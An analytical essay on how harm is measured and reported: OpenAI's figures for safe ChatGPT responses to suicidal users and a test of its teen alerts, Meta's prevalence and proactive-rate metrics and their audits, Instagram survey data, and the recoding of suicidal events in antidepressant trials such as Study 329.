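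OpenAI published its next figures in May, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It had changed its policies and training so that ChatGPT could recognise danger that builds up gradually, and had introduced short "safety summaries" that carry relevant warning signs from one conversation to another. On difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% and 52% respectively on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

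These percentages measure how much safe responses rose, while those of October 2025 measured how far *bad* responses had fallen, so the two sets can't be compared. A 50% improvement in safe responses could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which cuts bad responses by 75%, or from 20% to 30%, which cuts them by only 12.5%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting score, but a score that rose by 50% without passing 100% must have started at about 67% or lower. So on these tests, ChatGPT had been giving the intended response to suicidal users in at most two-thirds of cases. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability on a different set of long, difficult conversations. ChatGPT had not necessarily become worse, since the new tests looked for a kind of danger that the old ones may have largely missed.

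OpenAI has not said whether the definitions behind the weekly rates have changed too. The May update gives some reason to think they have, because a system that connects several conversations can recognise people whose risk isn't visible in any single one. If OpenAI used that system to recalculate the 0.15% rate for suicide, the rate might rise even if users had not changed. Without a new figure, people have continued to use the old one. In April 2026, Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) carried an article from the health news site STAT that still relied on the October rates and on 800 million weekly users.

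OpenAI has also published more favorable statistics about teenagers. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The category is so broad that a single homework question would presumably count, and a teen who asks one may also be talking to ChatGPT about self-harm. OpenAI later published its first report on teen use, in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teens use the chatbot for more than three hours without a break.

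凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' coverage, adds that in nearly half of the teen conversations with a break reminder, the user paused or left within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but people often stop using a chatbot without a reminder, and the news accounts mention no comparison group. They also mention no distress rates.

On the day of the teen report, an outside group published a test of OpenAI's system for alerting parents when a teenager's conversation suggests serious risk. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers from an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No alerts arrived. Because the testers had written the messages themselves, they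 knew every account should have triggered an alert and could check for missed cases without seeing anyone's private conversations.

OpenAI objected that the alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert, and that alerts came only for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. The dispute concerns the alert system, which may work differently from the detector behind the weekly rates. OpenAI could settle much of it by publishing how often its alerts miss a true case. The Youth AI Safety Institute had already asked for that figure in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*.

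## Meta's figures for harmful content

Meta has published harm figures for Facebook since May 2018 and later added Instagram, so its record is much longer than OpenAI's. Its Community Standards Enforcement Report came out quarterly for several years and has come out twice a year since 2026. EU law now requires large platforms to report on their moderation, but Meta chose its two headline measures itself. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that are of content that breaks Meta's rules. The proactive rate is the share of removed content that Meta found before a user reported it.

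### Prevalence

To estimate prevalence, Meta draws a sample of views, and reviewers label the content in each as violating or not. In an example from Meta's *Prevalence*, a figure of 0.18% to 0.20% for adult nudity means 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of content that broke the nudity rules. The range is a 95% confidence interval. Where violations are more common in one part of the platform, such as Groups, Meta may sample that part more heavily to narrow the range. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, it publishes only an upper limit.

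This method avoids some of the problems with OpenAI's rates. Reviewers see a sample of what people viewed, whether or not a classifier flagged it, so posts that Meta's detectors missed can still count. Meta also couldn't lower the figure by raising a detector's threshold, since that would probably increase prevalence by leaving more violating posts up. Counting views makes sense too, because a post that a million people see can do more harm than one that nobody opens.

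The result still depends on what reviewers call a violation, and the published range doesn't account for their mistakes. In late 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and review workflows. If that is right, the earlier range was too low, and the figure rose by about half while what users saw stayed roughly the same. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), better training had also raised the figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta deserves some credit for publishing corrections that made its platforms look worse, but outsiders had no way to find these errors.

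Meta announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. This could introduce detector errors into a figure that had mostly been free of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, in which a language model labels the sample and analysts can correct for its errors. Pinterest keeps the resulting prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, so Meta is still more open.

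### How a 97% proactive rate can hide a 4% removal rate

Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the metric as the amount of content Meta acted on before any user reported it, divided by all the content Meta acted on. Posts that Meta never acted on aren't counted, so two platforms can have the same proactive rate even if one removes nearly all hate speech and the other almost none.

| Per 10,000 hateful posts | Removed before a report | Removed after a report | Left up | Proactive rate | Share removed |
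|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 388 | 12 | 9,600 | 97% | 4% |
| Platform B | 8,730 | 270 | 1,000 | 97% | 90% |

If users of platform A gave up on reporting, it would remove 12 fewer posts and its proactive rate would rise to 100%.

Internal documents suggest that Facebook was much closer to platform A. Frances Haugen, a data scientist who left the company in 2021, copied tens of thousands of them, and her lawyers used them in complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In one document quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, staff wrote that Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech on the site, and that this was "actually an optimistic estimate". Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a longer extract, in which staff added that more rigorous estimates had come closer to 3%, and that the figure for violence and incitement was around 0.6%. A study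 found that Facebook acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan.

Haugen's lawyers selected these extracts to contradict the company's public statements, and the methods behind the estimates are mostly unknown. Kissane acknowledges that much context is missing, but several separate documents give estimates of a few per cent or less. One also suggests why the estimates are so low. Its writer describes training a classifier on labelled posts and letting it delete posts automatically at 95% precision, and predicts that this approach is "never going to make much of a dent". A classifier that handles context poorly can reach that precision only by missing most hate speech.

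In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that critics had misread the numbers. He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and said that Facebook had always treated prevalence as the more important measure. He reported that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%. He added that Facebook showed doubtful posts to fewer people without deleting them, and that a lower threshold for deletion would harm people who describe or condemn the abuse they have received.

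Rosen's figure is compatible with the leaked ones. If the 9,600 posts left up on platform A receive 500,000 of the platform's billion views, prevalence is 0.05%. Prevalence may well be the more useful number for an average user. It is less useful to someone in Afghanistan, or to a member of a group targeted by hate speech, because a global average can be low even when a small share of users see a lot of it.

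Facebook defined the proactive rate accurately, but journalists often overstated what it measured. Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020) reported that about 95% of the hate speech Facebook acted on was "proactively identified and stopped by artificial intelligence". Other outlets dropped the qualification and wrote that the company caught 95% of all hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made the same mistake before Congress. According to the testimony Kissane quotes, he correctly told senators in April 2018 that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content that Facebook *took down*. The next day he told a House committee that Facebook's systems could take down 99% of such content on the platform.

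### What the advisory group and EY could check

Facebook commissioned two outside reviews of these figures. The first came from the Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven academics chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), Facebook paid them a fixed fee in advance so that the payment could not depend on their conclusions.

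The group received confidential descriptions of how Facebook sampled and labelled content, and could question the engineers. But it had no access to user data and did not audit the labelling (Plumb 2019, *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts*). It judged the measures reasonable and in line with good practice. According to Facebook's summary, it also found that the company's system for checking its reviewers' accuracy was well designed, "if executed as described" (Plumb 2019, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*).

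Some of the group's 15 recommendations went further, including one that Facebook report removals as a share of all violating content, a number that later appeared in Haugen's documents. Facebook answered that this would require an entirely new labelling effort and was not a priority. It had a fair technical point, because a few posts receive most of the views, so a sample of views contains little information about the rest. But by 2021 its own staff had estimated the number for hate speech more than once.

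In another recommendation, the group came closer to questioning the definitions by asking Facebook to compare its reviewers' judgements with how users interpreted the rules. Facebook declined to use this as a standard, saying that users often don't know or understand the rules and that it could act on very few of their reports. It offered to research users' interpretations in other ways. The group could question whose definition should count, but it had no power to get the data.

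EY, a large accounting firm, carried out the second review and published its opinion in May 2022 in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). EY tested whether Meta had effective controls over how it prepared the figures, and whether Meta had calculated the figures for the last quarter of 2021 according to its own criteria. EY concluded that Meta's statements on both points were fair in all material respects.

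An auditor who tests the controls might catch a logging fault like the one Meta discovered in 2019. According to the company's *Corrections and adjustments*, the fault had distorted several of its measures for three quarters.

But EY explicitly gave no assurance about Meta's policies or about how Meta identified and labelled violations. It also warned that a different but acceptable technique "can result in materially different measurements". If reviewers had wrongly marked half of all hateful posts as harmless, the reported prevalence would have been half what it should have been, and EY could have given the same opinion. An appendix that EY did not examine states that at least two people review every sample, but Meta's explanation from March 2025 says only that two people "may" do so.

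### The Instagram survey

Instagram's researchers had meanwhile surveyed users about bad experiences. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015, returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021 and worked with Instagram's well-being team. The internal slides on the team's survey (Meta, 2024) later became a court exhibit.

The survey ran in June and July 2021 and went to a random sample of Instagram users. Each person answered questions about five of 22 problems, chosen at random. For each problem, people could answer "yes" for the last seven days, "yes" for an earlier time, or "no". Those who had experienced a problem recently then answered questions about where it happened, who did it and how they reacted.

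The survey results for 13- to 15-year-olds look very different from the prevalence figures that Meta published for Instagram a few months later. The survey figures for nudity and self-harm come from a 2025 deposition of Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, which Rozen (2026) reported in *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude*.

| Experience | Users aged 13–15 who reported it | Prevalence in the nearest Instagram category, late 2021 |
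|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% | None published |
| Saw unwanted nudity | 19% | 0.02–0.03% of views |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8% | At most 0.05% of views |
| Was bullied | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls | 0.05–0.06% of views |

In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Bejar argues that senior managers were publishing data that "grossly understated" harm. Some of his own numbers are too high, or at least preliminary. He mentions that the researchers lowered the figure for unwanted advances from 24.4% to 13%, but he also gives 21.8% for bullying, which is well above the rates for both boys and girls in the slides.

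He also told the senators that 51% of users had a negative experience every week, that only 1% of those people reported the content, and that 2% of the reports led to its removal. The 51% appears to be the share of people in the survey who had at least one of the 22 problems it asked about. These include seeing too many adverts, the app crashing and too few people seeing one's posts, so the figure is a poor measure of harm. Including such problems may also explain part of the low reporting rate, since users can't report a crash as offensive content.

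Meta responds that surveys and prevalence measure different things. Its spokesman Andy Stone stressed to Rozen that the nudity figure came from users' accounts of their experiences, not from a review of posts. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Stone also objects that the survey did not define an unwanted advance precisely. The slides confirm this. They also show that about a third of respondents dropped out before the last question, which asked their age, so the results for teenagers come only from those who finished.

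As Meta says, the two kinds of figure can differ widely without either being wrong, because a tiny share of views can affect a large share of people. Suppose each teenager sees 1,000 posts a week and 0.025% of views contain forbidden nudity, an average of one such view every four weeks. If those views were spread randomly, about 22% of teenagers would see at least one in any given week.

The different denominators explain only part of the gap. Among survey respondents of all ages who had received unwanted advances, 68.6% said it happened in private messages, which the prevalence figures leave out. Mosseri testified that most sexually explicit images also came through private messages. He gave users' privacy as a reason for caution in reviewing messages. That is a good reason, but a survey can count these experiences without anyone reading the messages.

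Meta's rules also leave out other harms. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021) explains that Meta's first published bullying figure, in 2021, included only cases that its reviewers could recognise without further information, such as a report from the victim. Bejar recalls that in his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not break its rules. In half of the experiences that teenagers considered most intense, the content looked harmless to his team. Banning more kinds of content would not help much with messages that seem friendly to everyone except the recipient.

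Instagram's researchers had also kept a group of users on a version of the app without the safety team's recent changes, to test whether those changes improved people's experience. Fewer users of the updated app reported disturbing violent images, but more had concerns about data privacy. Prevalence alone can't separate the effect of safety work from changes in what people post.

According to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*, Bejar and a colleague said that managers who had built careers on lowering prevalence resisted the survey approach. Stone called the idea of a conflict "absurd" and said Meta acted on both kinds of data. But Meta regularly publishes only the prevalence data. Mosseri testified that the company generally does not share survey results. The public learned of them through a whistleblower and lawsuits. Bejar wants regulators to require such surveys, with results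 published every quarter.

### Scam advertising

Unlike hate speech, scam ads earn Meta money directly. In late 2025, Reuters reported an internal estimate, which Meta disputed, that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. Meta required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser, similar to the 95% precision it wanted for deleting hate speech. Both thresholds protect innocent users from mistakes, but the advertising threshold also protected Meta's income.

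In March 2026, Meta began publishing some figures on scam ads. It removed more than 159 million in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is a proactive rate and has the same weakness as the one for hate speech. If scammers placed 200 million ads that year, Meta removed about 80% of them, and if they placed a billion, it removed about 16%. The announcement did not estimate how many scam ads people saw. The total also would not include the kind of ad that Singapore's police considered a scam but Meta's rules allowed.

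Prevalence would be a better measure here, partly because it is harder to manipulate. Meta's staff could clean up what Japanese regulators saw because they knew which searches the regulators were running. If prevalence were measured from a random sample of ad views, staff could not know in advance which ads to remove, so they would have to reduce scams everywhere to improve the figure.

### After the changes of January 2025

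In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes in moderation. It continued to search for illegal and severe violations, but relied more on user reports for the rest. It also switched off some automated systems and raised the thresholds of others. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes.

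Meta reported that by the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, while prevalence stayed largely the same for most kinds of violation. Removals and proactive rates fell in several policy areas. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the stable figures probably don't reflect what was happening on the platforms, because the changes also affected how Meta assesses violations. If Meta raises a removal threshold but leaves the rule alone, reviewers still count the posts that now stay up, so stable prevalence is evidence that the change did little damage. The objection is stronger when Meta changes the rule itself, because the old and new figures then measure different things. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*,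 Meta now calls its former hate speech category "hateful conduct".

Loosening the rules could hide an increase in harmful content. Suppose 0.03% of views break the old rules, and a third of these would be allowed under the new ones. The published figure should then fall to 0.02%. If it stays at 0.03%, views of content that is still forbidden have risen by half, but readers will think nothing has changed. Meta could check for this by having reviewers label one sample under both sets of rules. It did something comparable in 2022, when it changed the formula for the proactive rate and published results from both methods. The advisory group had asked Meta in 2019 to find ways to account for rule changes. The latest entry in Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* dates from August 2024.

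Meta usually compares each report with the last one, which can also obscure a trend. Its summaries describe prevalence as consistent in most areas. Violent and graphic content on Facebook has been an exception several times, and its figures since late 2024 look quite different side by side.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views with violent and graphic content |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% |
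| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

The figure roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributed the first increase to more sharing of such content and to its efforts to avoid mistaken removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest increase to "real world events". Wars and attacks do produce violent images, and the new AI measurement tools may also have affected the latest figure. But looser enforcement probably contributed, since Meta gave it as one cause of the first increase.

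The changes also led Meta to publish the accuracy of its removals, which the advisory group had requested six years earlier. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Social Media Today. By mid-2026 the averages were around 91% and 92%. Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is far lower than the error rate of about one in ten removals, mostly because it is a share of everything people posted instead of what Meta removed. Social Media Today adds that a company that removes much less will make fewer mistakes.

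### The New Mexico verdict

In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements about safety and had unfairly taken advantage of children's inexperience, WTOP reported in *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

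Jurors examined specific statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis. They also had a checklist of things that prosecutors accused Meta of knowing and not disclosing. The items described in Lee's Associated Press report, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, include the prevalence of content about teen suicide and Meta's trouble keeping children under 13 off its platforms. None of these is an accusation that Meta miscalculated a published rate, so the prosecutors did not have to show the kind of error that EY had looked for.

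## How antidepressant makers coded suicidal events, and what recoding found

None of Meta's outside reviewers relabelled the posts behind its figures, but outsiders have twice reclassified the events behind antidepressant makers' reports. After concerns arose in 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had experts recode possible suicidal events from 25 trials in children and teenagers. About ten years later, a group of academics recoded one trial, Study 329, partly from the original patient files. Both groups found suicidal events that the companies had recorded under other labels. But the FDA's experts also rejected more than half of the suicide attempts that companies had reported, and the drugs' estimated risk fell.

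### Study 329 and "emotional lability"

SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, began Study 329 in 1994 to test its antidepressant paroxetine in depressed adolescents. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors at 12 North American centres randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The trial excluded anyone who had a definite suicide plan or had attempted suicide during their current depression.

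The psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a ghostwriter from a medical communications company wrote all the drafts, with limited input from the named authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine off-label, meaning for a use the regulator had not approved.

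The trial doctors looked for side effects by asking patients a neutral question, such as whether they felt different in any way, and wrote down the answer in their own words. The company later replaced those words with standard terms from its own dictionary. It coded a sore throat as "pharyngitis", which means inflammation, although this type of antidepressant can also cause a sore throat through muscle spasm. It coded most suicidal thoughts and self-harm as "emotional lability", which normally means rapid changes of mood.

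The 2001 article reported five such patients on paroxetine, three on imipramine and one on placebo. It listed suicidal thoughts and gestures in brackets as examples of emotional lability, so a careful reader could have noticed them.

### How a label hides a signal

When a company codes a suicidal event as emotional lability, someone who looks for suicide in the results table won't find that event, and a regulator combining several companies' trials can't add up the suicidal events. The doctor's words stay in the file, and the patient still counts towards the total number of side effects.

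Broad headings can hide even more. Keller and colleagues had no separate heading for psychiatric side effects and put them under "nervous system", together with dizziness and headache. They reported 115 nervous system events on paroxetine, not quite twice the 65 on placebo. Dizziness and headache, which are common on placebo too, made up 54 of the 115 and 50 of the 65. Without them, paroxetine had 61 events, about four times the 15 on placebo.

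Narrow terms can have a similar effect if a report leaves out rare events. The 2001 article listed only side effects that reached 5% of patients, or at least five of the 93 patients on paroxetine. Suppose ten of them became agitated, and the company coded four as agitated, three as anxious and three as nervous. None of these terms would appear in the table, even though about one patient in nine had the problem.

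Doctors' opinions about causes can also make a difference between drug and placebo look smaller. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo, but according to the article, the treating doctors blamed paroxetine for only one of the eleven. Le Noury and colleagues found some of these judgements implausible. One doctor, who knew a patient was taking the placebo, called a suicidal event "definitely related to treatment" because the treatment wasn't working.

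### How Columbia University recoded the events

The FDA came across the label "emotional lability" while reviewing paroxetine data. When its staff checked other antidepressant trials in young people, they also found mistakes in the opposite direction. For example, a patient who had slapped herself in the face was listed as having attempted suicide. The agency decided that such labels could cause a false alarm as easily as hide a danger, and it commissioned researchers at Columbia University and the New York State Psychiatric Institute to reclassify the events.

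The material came from 25 trials of nine drugs, with 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. Drug companies had sponsored 24 of the trials. At the FDA's request, the companies searched their databases for fragments of words such as "suic", "overdos", "hang" and "cut", and discarded obvious errors, such as the "gas" in "gastrointestinal". They found 114 possibly suicidal events. They also had to say which of these were suicide attempts, but the FDA gave them no definition of a suicide attempt.

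A word search misses events that doctors described in other terms. The researchers therefore added every accidental injury, overdose and serious adverse event, which brought the total to 427. The additions also made it harder for the raters to guess how a company had classified an event, because most of the events had never been called suicidal.

Company staff wrote a short narrative of each event from the trial records and other sources, such as hospital notes. The FDA then removed the names of the drug and the company, the patient's main diagnosis, and any sign of whether the patient had taken the drug or the placebo. It also removed the names of all other medicines, since these could hint at the side effects of a particular antidepressant. The Columbia researchers deleted the labels that the companies and the trial doctors had given each event, including whether they had considered it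 serious.

Nine suicide experts rated the narratives. None of them worked for Columbia or had taken part in the companies' trials. Three experts read each narrative independently, and if they disagreed, they reread it and then discussed it. They used eight categories, which became known as the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment.

| Category | How the FDA used it |
|---|---|
| Completed suicide | None occurred |
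| Suicide attempt (self-injury with at least some intent to die) | Main analysis |
| Preparation for suicide | Main analysis |
| Suicidal thoughts | Main analysis |
| Self-injury, intent unknown | Added in a worst-case analysis |
| Not enough information | Added in a worst-case analysis |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | Not counted |
| Other, such as an accident | Not counted |

The experts could infer intent from the circumstances. They would treat a gunshot to the head as a suicide attempt even if the patient denied it, whereas cuts on the legs usually suggested self-injury without a wish to die. Because unclear cases had their own categories, the FDA could calculate the risk with and without them. OpenAI reports a rate of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but no worst-case rate that includes unclear cases.

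All three experts agreed on 86% of the events at the first reading. Four FDA reviewers who did not specialise in suicide then classified a sample of 15% of the narratives, in which difficult cases were overrepresented, and matched the experts 89% of the time. Their agreement after adjustment for chance was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, so people outside the original group could evidently apply the definitions.

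### Errors in both directions

The experts added 26 events to the 114 that the companies had called possibly suicidal, and removed 12.

| Added as possibly suicidal | Events | Removed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 13 | Self-injury without suicidal intent | 9 |
| Not enough information, but reason for suspicion | 7 | Psychiatric event without suicidality | 2 |
| Self-injury, intent unknown | 4 | Accidental injury | 1 |
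| Suicide attempt | 1 | | |
| Preparation for suicide | 1 | | |

One of the added cases was an 11-year-old who had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself, originally labelled "exacerbation of major depressive disorder". The researchers found him only because he had gone to hospital, which made the event serious enough for the wider search. Both searches could easily have missed a child who made the same threat but stayed at home.

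The number of suicide attempts changed much more. Counting only each patient's most severe event, the companies had reported 78 attempts, while the experts found 34, rejecting 45 of those reported and adding one. Even the broader group of definitely suicidal events, which includes suicidal thoughts and preparation, came to 97, fewer than the 114 possible events the companies had started with.

The companies counted more than twice as many suicide attempts as the recoding found, so it would have been wrong to assume that a manufacturer's count must be too low. They may have preferred to report too much once the regulator was asking, much as Amazon later did with suspected abuse images. They also had no definition to follow.

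These comparisons don't show how many events the companies' original coding hid. The 114 came from a search the FDA ordered when it already knew about "emotional lability". If a doctor had written "suicidal" and the company had recoded it as "emotional lability", the search should have found the doctor's word. The 26 additions are events that were still missing after the companies looked again.

The experts also depended on what the companies put in the narratives. Removing a drug's name prevents bias in the rating, but it can't supply details that the company's writer left out or the trial doctor never asked about.

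### The FDA's 2006 analysis

Three FDA scientists, Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, published the resulting analysis in 2006. They left out two of the 25 trials because those had no randomised placebo comparison, and added a federally funded trial whose events other raters had classified by the same system. That gave them 24 trials with 4,582 patients.

| Trials | Risk ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, drug against placebo | 95% confidence interval |
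|---|---|---|
| Depression, newer antidepressants of paroxetine's type (SSRIs) | 1.66 | 1.02–2.68 |
| All conditions, all drugs | 1.95 | 1.28–2.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.95 means that such events were nearly twice as common on the drugs, affecting about 4% of patients on an antidepressant and 2% on placebo. Only one of the 24 trials showed a statistically significant difference by itself, so the finding depended on combining the trials, which required all of them to use the same definitions. For SSRIs in depression, the lower end of the confidence interval is so close to 1 that coding a few events differently could have made the result non-significant.

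For young patients with depression, recoding produced a lower estimate of the risk of suicidal events than the FDA had calculated from the companies' labels. The new estimate was also more precise, which made the evidence against the drugs more reliable.

No one in the trials died by suicide, but the trials were far too small and short to show whether antidepressants changed the suicide rate. If one depressed teenager in 1,000 died by suicide each year, about one death would be expected among 4,582 patients followed for ten weeks.

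The trials may also have exaggerated the difference. Doctors recorded suicidal thoughts only when patients happened to mention them. A patient with side effects from the drug talks to the doctor more often, so has more chances to mention them. A patient who is getting better may also mention such thoughts for the first time. Blinded raters can't correct for this bias, because it arises before anyone writes down the event.

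### The 2015 reanalysis of Study 329

Le Noury and colleagues belonged to an initiative that asks companies to correct misreported trials and publishes a new analysis if they don't. GSK showed no intention of correcting Study 329, so the group reanalyzed the trial. Their coders worked from the doctors' original words without seeing which drug each patient had taken. They used the dictionary that is now standard for drug side effects, whose terms are closer to what the doctors wrote.

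| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The share of paroxetine patients with suicidal events rose from about 5% in the 2001 article to about 12% in the reanalysis. The placebo count also rose, so these events were about five times as common on paroxetine in both analyses. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only one or two placebo cases, but readers who knew what "emotional lability" meant could already have seen the imbalance in 2001.

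Some of the increase is because Le Noury and colleagues included events from the weeks when patients were tapering off the drug, and the company's count of seven did not. They also note that others might classify a few of the patients differently and get different totals.

Le Noury and colleagues found a similar problem in the reasons patients left the trial. The company's report attributed one withdrawal from paroxetine in the first eight weeks to an overdose, and no others to suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It placed six patients in a catch-all category that included "intercurrent illness", an illness that happens to occur during a trial. After reading the files, the researchers concluded that five patients had stopped paroxetine because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with one on placebo.

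GSK provided about 77,000 pages of those files, but only on a remote computer that showed one page at a time and didn't allow printing. The team took about a thousand hours to read a third of the files, and at least 1,000 pages were missing. In the 93 files they checked, they found 50 side effects that the company had never copied into its summary, 23 of them in patients on paroxetine.

The choice of files may have favoured finding harm from paroxetine. The team picked patients who had left the trial and eight others known to have become suicidal, so it read a third of the paroxetine files but a quarter of the placebo files. Some of the researchers also had financial interests. David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. The team made its data public, so others can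 check the coding.

GSK told the team that the 2001 article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors, and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading. Ten of the original investigators replied to the reanalysis in 2016, arguing that they had followed good research practice for the time. This defence has some merit, because the dictionary was the one SmithKline Beecham used at the time, and its staff had derived it from an earlier FDA system. The company had not invented it to hide suicidal events in Study 329.

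That weakens the accusation of deliberate concealment, but a company can inherit a bad category in good faith and still benefit from keeping it. New York's attorney general took a harsher view. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that he sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data to make paroxetine seem safe and effective for depressed children.

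### From recoding to asking every patient

The FDA later required the Columbia categories for trials of antidepressants in adults and of other drugs that act on the brain, including anticonvulsants. The companies still did much of the work. *Suicidality and divalproex sodium* describes how this worked for one anticonvulsant, made by Abbott. Abbott still held the data, but the search for suicidal events in 14 of its trials, with 2,319 patients, had to follow instructions from the FDA on what to look for.

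Better categories don't help if nobody has asked the patient about suicide. *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments in children* explains that in 2010 the FDA recommended that all trials in psychiatric patients use a questionnaire that matches the Columbia categories. Doctors ask every patient the same simple questions, so patients on the drug no longer get more chances to report suicidal thoughts just because they have more side effects to discuss.

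Sheehan, Giddens and Sheehan warn that the system's problems could make results hard to compare between clinics and over time, and could lead to errors in drug safety research. David Sheehan developed a competing scale, so he has an interest in the matter.

Researchers have since used the categories to test automated detection. For *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, they labeled children's emergency department records by hand, using an adapted version of the categories, and checked computer methods against those labels. The methods' developers could therefore test them against a definition they had not written.

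### Did the boxed warning do harm?

In September 2004, the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, about suicidality in young patients. The Hospitalist's *Clinical perspective on pediatric depression* reports that the advisers wanted it on all antidepressants. The FDA adopted the warning and later extended it to young adults. Critics have argued ever since that the warning frightened doctors and families away from treatment, and that untreated depression caused more suicidal behaviour than the drugs would have.

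The best-known evidence for this is a study of US health insurance records that Christine Lu and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2014. After the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% compared with the earlier trend, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%, and deaths by suicide did not change.

Lu and colleagues also had a classification problem, because their records often didn't say whether a poisoning was deliberate. They used all poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts, which includes accidents and leaves out attempts by other means. Their critics thought the proxy was too poor to show that attempts had risen. The evidence that prescriptions fell is much stronger than the evidence that the fall caused harm.

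Studies that compare treated and untreated people don't settle the question either. In research by Mark Olfson, reported by HealthDay (2006), children on antidepressants were 1.5 times as likely to attempt suicide as untreated children, and 15 times as likely to die by suicide. Olfson found no such pattern in adults. Doctors tend to prescribe drugs to the patients they are most worried about, which would raise both ratios even if the drugs were harmless. The ratio for deaths must also depend on very few cases. *Relationship Between Antidepressants and Suicide Attempts*, a study of 226,866 American veterans with depression, found fewer attempts among those who took antidepressants, but the veterans were adults and the 2004 warning was about children.

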